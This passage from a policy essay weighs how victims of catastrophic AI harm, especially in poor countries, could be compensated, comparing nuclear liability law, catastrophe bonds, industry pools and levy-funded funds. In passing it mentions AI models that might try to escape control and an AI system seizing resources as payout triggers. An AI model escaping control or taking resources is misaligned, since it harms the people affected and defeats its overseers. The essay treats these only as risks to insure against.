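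An accident that kills 1,000 people would therefore cost a company $10 billion at $10 million per death, but only $500 million in a country where the figure is $500,000. If a $1 million safeguard would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of that accident, it would save the company $10 million in expected damages in the rich country, so the company would install it. In the poorer country it would save only $500,000, so the company would not. Damages set this way also give the company a reason to put its most dangerous work in the poorer country, which is the reasoning of the Summers memo.

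Economists have a reasonable defense of lower figures. Malawi's government has little money, and if it spent $10 million to prevent each road death, it would have to give up vaccines that save far more lives for the same sum. This argument applies when Malawi spends its own budget, but not when a Californian company decides how much to spend on protecting Malawians, because that money would not otherwise have gone to Malawian vaccines.

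A uniform amount would remove the incentive even if it were well below $10 million. At $2 million per death, the accident would cost $2 billion wherever it happened. The lawyer Kenneth Feinberg ran the fund that Congress created for families of people killed on September 11, 2001. Awards for a death ranged from $250,000 to $7.1 million, mostly because the victims had earned different incomes, and Feinberg later concluded that every family should have received the same amount.

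Governments have disputed this question before. In 1995, a chapter of a UN climate panel report valued deaths in rich countries at about ten times as much as deaths in poor ones. Delegates from developing countries objected, and the summary that governments approved did not endorse the figures. An international AI fund would face the same dispute as soon as it published a payment schedule.

### When the bill exceeds the company

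Compensating for one million deaths at $10 million each would cost $10 trillion. Anthropic is a good test of whether a leading developer could pay, because it had to publish its accounts before going public. On 30 June 2026 it held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments (Dina, *Anthropic IPO*, 2026). Apart from banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had more cash (Williams, *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, 2026). Anthropic's share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). If all of that went to the company and it had spent nothing since June, it would have about $213 billion, or 2.1 percent of the $10 trillion.

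The company could not make up the difference from its market value, which briefly passed $2 trillion on the first day of trading (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). That value reflects the profits investors expect, and few would expect profits from a company that owed $10 trillion. Much of the cash also has other uses. One equipment lease commits Anthropic to about $125.2 billion in rent over five years (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's total commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion.

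A company in this position is judgment-proof, and limited liability makes the problem worse because shareholders generally can't lose more than they invested. Shareholders who sold before the disaster would keep their profit.

This greatly weakens liability as a reason to spend on safety. If a decision carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of the $10 trillion disaster, the expected harm would be $1 billion, but Anthropic's expected loss would be about $21 million. Fear of lawsuits would justify spending $20 million to avoid that risk, but not $30 million. Managers have other reasons to be careful, including their own survival, but these don't depend on liability law.

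Insurance is the usual way to cover damages that could exceed a company's assets. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident. The warning is a fair description of the insurance market, though not a forecast, since companies list remote dangers in such filings partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits.

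### How nuclear liability works

Nuclear power faced the same problem in the 1950s, and Kierans and colleagues regard it as the closest parallel to frontier AI. American companies hesitated to build reactors because one accident could bankrupt them, and private insurers would cover only a small part of the possible damage. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it has amended several times.

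In most countries, the basic rule is that only the operator of a reactor pays for an accident, whether or not it was careless. Lawyers call this channeling. It spares victims from working out whether a valve maker, a designer or a contractor was at fault. The United States gets nearly the same result by making the operator's insurance cover anyone who is liable.

The operator must also have financial backing. Each American nuclear plant site carries $500 million in private insurance, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident costs more, the owners of the 95 reactors in an industry pool pay up to $158 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service (2025) estimates that the pool would provide about $15.0 billion, bringing the total to about $15.5 billion. A 5 percent surcharge could bring the total to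 a little over $16 billion.

Reactor operators would pay into the pool only after an accident, at most about $25 million a year per reactor, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. If payouts exceed 15 percent of the pool, a federal court has to approve a plan for who gets paid first. Above the cap, victims have no further claim on the industry, and Congress has committed only to consider whether to provide more help.

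*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes three layers of compensation for nuclear accidents in Europe under the Paris Convention and the Brussels agreement that supplements it. The operator's insurance provides at least €700 million, the country with the reactor at least €500 million more, and the member countries together at least €300 million, for a total of at least €1.5 billion. Claims go to the courts of the country where the accident happened. Victims generally have ten years to claim for damaged property and, under a 2004 amendment, thirty years for injuries, because cancers can take decades to appear. The separate Vienna Convention lets each country set its own ceiling.

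The 2011 Fukushima accident cost far more than any of these limits. Japanese law sets no cap on an operator's liability, but it required only ¥120 billion of financial cover for the plant. By 2024 the operator, TEPCO, had paid more than ¥10 trillion, or about $70 billion, in compensation. It could pay this only because a body backed by the Japanese government advanced the money, which TEPCO and other power companies are repaying over decades. The same compensation in the United States would be more than four times the cap.

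Foreign victims have struggled to win compensation. Several hundred American sailors who took part in the Fukushima relief effort sued TEPCO in California, saying radiation had made them ill. The court dismissed those claims, so the sailors would have to sue TEPCO in Japan. They also sued General Electric, which had designed reactors at the plant, but the court applied Japanese law, which makes only the operator liable.

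After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, farmers across Europe lost crops and livestock to fallout. The Soviet Union belonged to neither the Paris nor the Vienna convention on nuclear liability and paid them nothing, so their own governments compensated many of them. The two conventions also worked separately until the late 1980s, so an accident in a country in the Paris convention did not automatically create liability to victims in one in the Vienna convention. China, which has a large nuclear industry, belongs to neither.

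A newer treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, gives foreign victims better protection. It adds an international fund to the money the reactor's home country must provide, and reserves half of that fund for victims outside the home country. The United States and Japan are members, but most countries are not.

### Applying the nuclear model to AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes making frontier developers alone liable, without proof of fault, for "critical AI occurrences", which are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Developers would have to buy insurance, and their liability would be capped.

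Trout argues that a liability cap well above a company's assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would make the company pay more than it does now, because bankruptcy already limits what it can pay. This is his answer to the concern that a cap rewards recklessness. He suggests that a cap much greater than about $200 billion would reduce how much AI developers build without making them more careful. But Anthropic alone may now have $213 billion, so by his reasoning the cap should be higher. People who think the risks of AI exceed the benefits would also welcome less development.

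Trout's best argument for insurance is that a premium turns a distant and uncertain loss into a bill the company has to pay this year. This matters because the developers who underestimate the danger are the most likely to push ahead and lead the industry. An insurer that one accident could ruin would also have good reason to inspect the company and pay for safety research. American nuclear operators have their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the regulator, and the chief executive and the chief operating officer lost their jobs.

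Nuclear inspectors can recognize a badly maintained pump, but AI researchers have no settled test for whether a model would try to escape control. An insurer would learn more about a developer's security and test procedures than about the model itself. Inspections could still have caught the open internet connections behind the 2026 break-ins.

It is less clear who could claim compensation. Nuclear operators' liability under the Price-Anderson Act extends to harm abroad from an accident in the United States, and a law for AI could copy that rule. Without it, the AI industry's insurance might cover people in California but not in Malawi.

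### Making developers pay

Gabriel Weil's proposal would make developers pay punitive damages for near misses. A foreign victim could collect if a court accepted the case. As compensation, though, the money would go to the wrong people. If the penalty for each near miss were $8 billion, as in one example, the victim of a small accident would receive the full amount, and the people killed in a later catastrophe would get none of it. Several American states already take a share of punitive damages for public funds, and a legislature could set such a share aside for future victims.

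In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman proposes that if a catastrophe cost more than the responsible company could pay, all the other frontier developers would cover the rest. A formula based on things like computing power and AI revenue would set each developer's share in proportion to its risk, much as the US agency that insures bank deposits charges riskier banks more.

Suppose a developer caused $500 billion in harm and could pay only $200 billion. A rival that accounted for half of the rest of the industry's risk would owe half of the $300 billion shortfall, or $150 billion. That rival would have a strong reason to ask beforehand how the developer tested its models, and to share safety techniques it might otherwise keep to itself. The nuclear pool works the same way but caps payments at $158 million per reactor, while Friedman's summary of the plan includes no such limit.

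Competitors who monitor each other can also collude. AI users are already suing developers over their public agreement to slow down together, so a law creating shared liability would have to say which kinds of cooperation are legal. A catastrophe would also reduce the value of every AI company just when the surviving companies had to pay. And the plan would add money for compensation without changing who can sue, so a Malawian would benefit only if she had a valid claim against the developer that caused the harm.

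### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already use investors' money to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes the same for AI. A developer would set up a separate legal entity that sells bonds and keeps the proceeds in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a high yearly return. If a specified disaster happens, the proceeds go toward the damage and the investors lose their money. Otherwise they get it back when the bond ends.

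The article assumes that investors would lose 2 percent of their money in an average year and demand a return of 10 to 14 percent. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support $350 million to $500 million in bonds. The article suggests the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Developers with worse scores on an independent safety index would pay more, so the bonds would reward caution even if no disaster occurred.

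A court judgment would be an accurate but slow trigger. Bonds could instead pay out when a measurable event happens, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a certain amount of resources or losses across the industry passing a threshold. Measurable triggers are fast but can miss real disasters. The World Bank sold pandemic bonds in 2017 to help poor countries. When Ebola killed more than 2,200 people in eastern Congo between 2018 and 2020, the bonds paid nothing, because their terms also required at least 20 deaths in a second country.

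The pandemic bonds paid about $196 million to 64 poor countries in 2020, after COVID-19 had spread around the world. Foreigners can therefore benefit from a catastrophe bond without suing anyone, if the contract names them. If a bond covers only a developer's legal liability, they would still have to sue.

The table compares these sums with the $10 trillion cost of one million deaths. The last row assumes five developers as rich as Anthropic, which overstates the wealth of some of them.

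| Source of money | Amount | Share of the cost | Per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI catastrophe bonds | $0.5 billion | 0.005% | $500 |
| Paris and Brussels agreements | about $1.7 billion | 0.02% | $1,700 |
| US nuclear insurance and pool | $15.5 billion | 0.16% | $15,500 |
| One developer | $213 billion | 2.1% | $213,000 |
| Five developers together | $1.07 trillion | 10.7% | $1.07 million |

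Even the largest sum covers about a tenth of the cost. But if a disaster killed 1,000 people, the American nuclear arrangement could pay $10 million per death and have $5.5 billion left. Insurance and pooling are well suited to harm on that scale, and they seem more likely to be used for a cyberattack on one country's hospitals than for a catastrophe that kills millions.

### Funds that pay without a trial

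A compensation fund pays people who can show they were harmed, without asking them to prove that anyone was careless. The international oil spill funds are the best-established example of a cross-border scheme. The shipowner pays first, up to a limit. A fund that collects money from companies receiving large amounts of oil by sea then pays more, and victims can claim if the spill damaged a member country. After the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, claims exceeded the money available by so much that the fund at first paid only 15 percent of each proven loss.

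During the COVID-19 pandemic, the vaccine-sharing program COVAX ran a similar scheme for people seriously injured by a vaccine in 92 poorer countries and territories. Claimants did not have to prove fault, and a small levy on each dose helped to finance the scheme. Tran points out that it reached conflict zones and countries with weak courts, where suing a manufacturer would have been hopeless. But the payment for a death was about twelve times the country's GDP per person, which would be only several thousand dollars in Malawi, so the scheme still valued poor people's lives less.

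An AI fund could charge developers a levy on revenue or computing power. A panel of experts could release payment once it found that an AI system had contributed to the harm, even if nobody could say which developer's model it was. That would help the victims of a virus designed with a chatbot, since investigators might never identify the chatbot. Deciding which harms qualify would be difficult. A clinic usually has a record of which vaccine a patient received, but a bank that lost money in a cyberattack may not know whether the attackers used AI at all.

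A fund could more easily compensate moderators with PTSD, since employment records show who did the work. Developers could pay into it for each hour of data work they commission, and an injured worker in Nairobi could claim without first settling whether Meta was the employer. This would cost developers little, since a levy of 10 cents an hour on 10 million hours of work a year would come to $1 million.

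Tran considers how such arrangements might fit together worldwide. The likely combination is strict liability for one responsible party, pooled money for victims, and governments that share the largest losses. The purpose is to cover foreign victims, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* deliberately does not propose a specific design, leaving open who would pay how much and what would trigger payment.

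Whether compensation worked would depend partly on which company was held responsible. A hospital in Vietnam might use a medical chatbot that a small local firm built on a model from Meta, and the local firm could not pay for a disaster. Making Meta liable would help patients, but Meta may have no control over what the local firm changed.

Governments would also have to decide whether taxpayers should contribute. Tran objects that public money could let companies keep the profits while everyone else bears the losses. The case for public money was stronger with vaccines, which protect even people who never buy them. But a government that encourages risky AI development for military or economic advantage has less excuse for not contributing.

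The cost also has to fall on the right countries. Tran worries that compulsory national coverage would exclude poor countries. The Brussels agreement suggests a way around this. It divides the shared layer among member governments, mostly by their reactor capacity and partly by the size of their economies. If AI contributions depended mainly on computing power, the United States and China would pay the most and Malawi almost nothing. That would be fair, but the United States and China might refuse to join because of it.

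### Paying exposed countries in advance

If a death is valued at $10 million, fair payment for the farmer's illustrative 1-in-100,000 chance of dying in an AI catastrophe would be $100. At $500,000 per death, it would be $5. Paying each of the 6.45 billion people outside the United States and China would cost $645 billion at the higher rate and about $32 billion at the lower one.

A share of AI revenue would raise much less at present. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $67 billion annualized. One percent of that is $670 million, or about 10 cents for each person outside the two countries. Giving it only to the poorest countries, which have roughly 700 million people, would provide nearly $1 per person. AI revenue is growing quickly, so the same percentage could be worth having within a few years.

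The closest precedent is the UN fund for climate loss and damage, which helps developing countries with harm from climate change that they cannot adapt to. Governments agreed to create it in 2022, after about three decades of pressure from small island states. By late 2025 they had pledged just under $800 million and paid in roughly half of that. The fund had not paid for any projects and was just beginning to invite applications for $250 million. One widely cited estimate puts the losses at between $290 billion and $580 billion a year by 2030, so the pledges would cover less than 0.3 percent of one year's losses.

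Rich countries insisted on separating the fund from liability, and the decision that set it up states that the arrangements do not involve liability or compensation. Contributions are therefore voluntary, and no country can claim a payment as a right. That condition made agreement possible but also made the fund easy to leave. The United States, which had pledged $17.5 million, withdrew from the fund's board in 2025.

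An AI fund that copied this model would probably be easier to create than a treaty on strict liability, but just as easy to neglect. A fixed levy on developers would be more dependable than yearly pledges. The agreement should also state that people who accept the money keep the right to sue. Otherwise, a company could argue that the farmer had sold her claim for 10 cents.

Advance payments could also make exposed countries less cautious. A government that received 1 percent of AI revenue would lose income if developers slowed down, so it might oppose a safety rule that would protect its citizens. A fixed yearly sum, or one that rose when developers took greater risks, would reduce this problem.

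### Harm that no payment can reach

Compensation helps only while banks can transfer money, courts can settle disputes and shops have goods to sell. If a nuclear war stopped the grain trade, a victim in Egypt could not buy food with a payment from a compensation fund. The fund's investments would probably also have lost most of their value. For disasters of that kind, stores of food and medicine placed in vulnerable countries beforehand would do more good than a larger fund.

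Neither stores nor funds would be of any use after human extinction. According to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic told investors in its filing that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". At $10 million per person, the loss of everyone alive would come to $82 quadrillion, roughly 700 years of the world's economic output. This estimate is useful only for deciding what to do before such a disaster.

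Some financial tools can discourage a developer even from risking extinction, because they cost it money while it is still in business. Examples are insurance premiums, bond payments that rise with a poor safety score, and penalties for near misses. A refundable deposit would not help much, because a developer that caused extinction would lose everything else too.

A government could also charge a fee equal to the expected harm before allowing a training run. For a one-in-a-million chance of extinction the fee would be $82 billion, and for a one-in-a-thousand chance it would be $82 trillion, which no company could pay. But the probability is so uncertain that officials could set the fee a thousand times too high or too low. Until they can measure the probability better, it would be more practical to require developers to meet a safety standard before a training run, and to use fees and insurance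 for the smaller harms that money can repair.
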